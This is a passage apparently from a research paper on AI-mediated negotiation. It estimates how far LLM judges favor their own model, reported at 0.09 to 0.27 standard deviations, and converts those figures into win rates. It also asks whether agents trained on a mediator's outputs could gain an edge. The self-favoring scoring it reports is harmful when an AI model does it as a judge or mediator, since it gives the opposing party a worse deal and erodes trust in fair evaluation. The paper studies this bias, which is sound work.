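The student models in the main leakage experiments had 7 or 14 billion parameters and wrote single answers. Ng and colleagues' complaint benchmark is closer to mediation because it includes large commercial models that talk with a customer over several turns and may offer compensation. Each of the four judges gave its own model more credit than the other judges did, by between 0.09 standard deviations (GPT-5) and 0.27 (Llama-3.3-70B).

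We can roughly convert these figures into win rates. Suppose two equally good agents receive scores that vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds $d$ to one of them. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, that agent scores higher with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives about 52.5 percent for GPT-5 and 57.6 percent for Llama. If the surplus were again split according to win rates, an opponent of Llama's agent would expect 42.4 percent and leave, while an opponent of GPT-5's agent would expect 47.5 percent and stay. Ng and colleagues also found that the judges mostly agreed on the agents' ranking, so the bias would matter mainly between agents of similar quality.

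These figures measure how much a judge favors itself, not how much it favors models trained on its outputs. GPT-5 didn't favor the older OpenAI models. It gave GPT-4o about the same scores as the other judges did, and it scored GPT-4o mini slightly lower than they did. We can't assume that a large mediator would favor a model distantly derived from it as much as it favors itself.

In judging studies, the judge receives finished answers, but a mediator can ask questions first. In the web domain experiment, GPT-4.1 asked each side about its interests before proposing anything. An agent trained on the mediator's outputs might interpret these questions better and give more useful replies. That agent could then get a better deal because the mediator had more information about its side's interests, even if the mediator evaluated both sides' proposals fairly.
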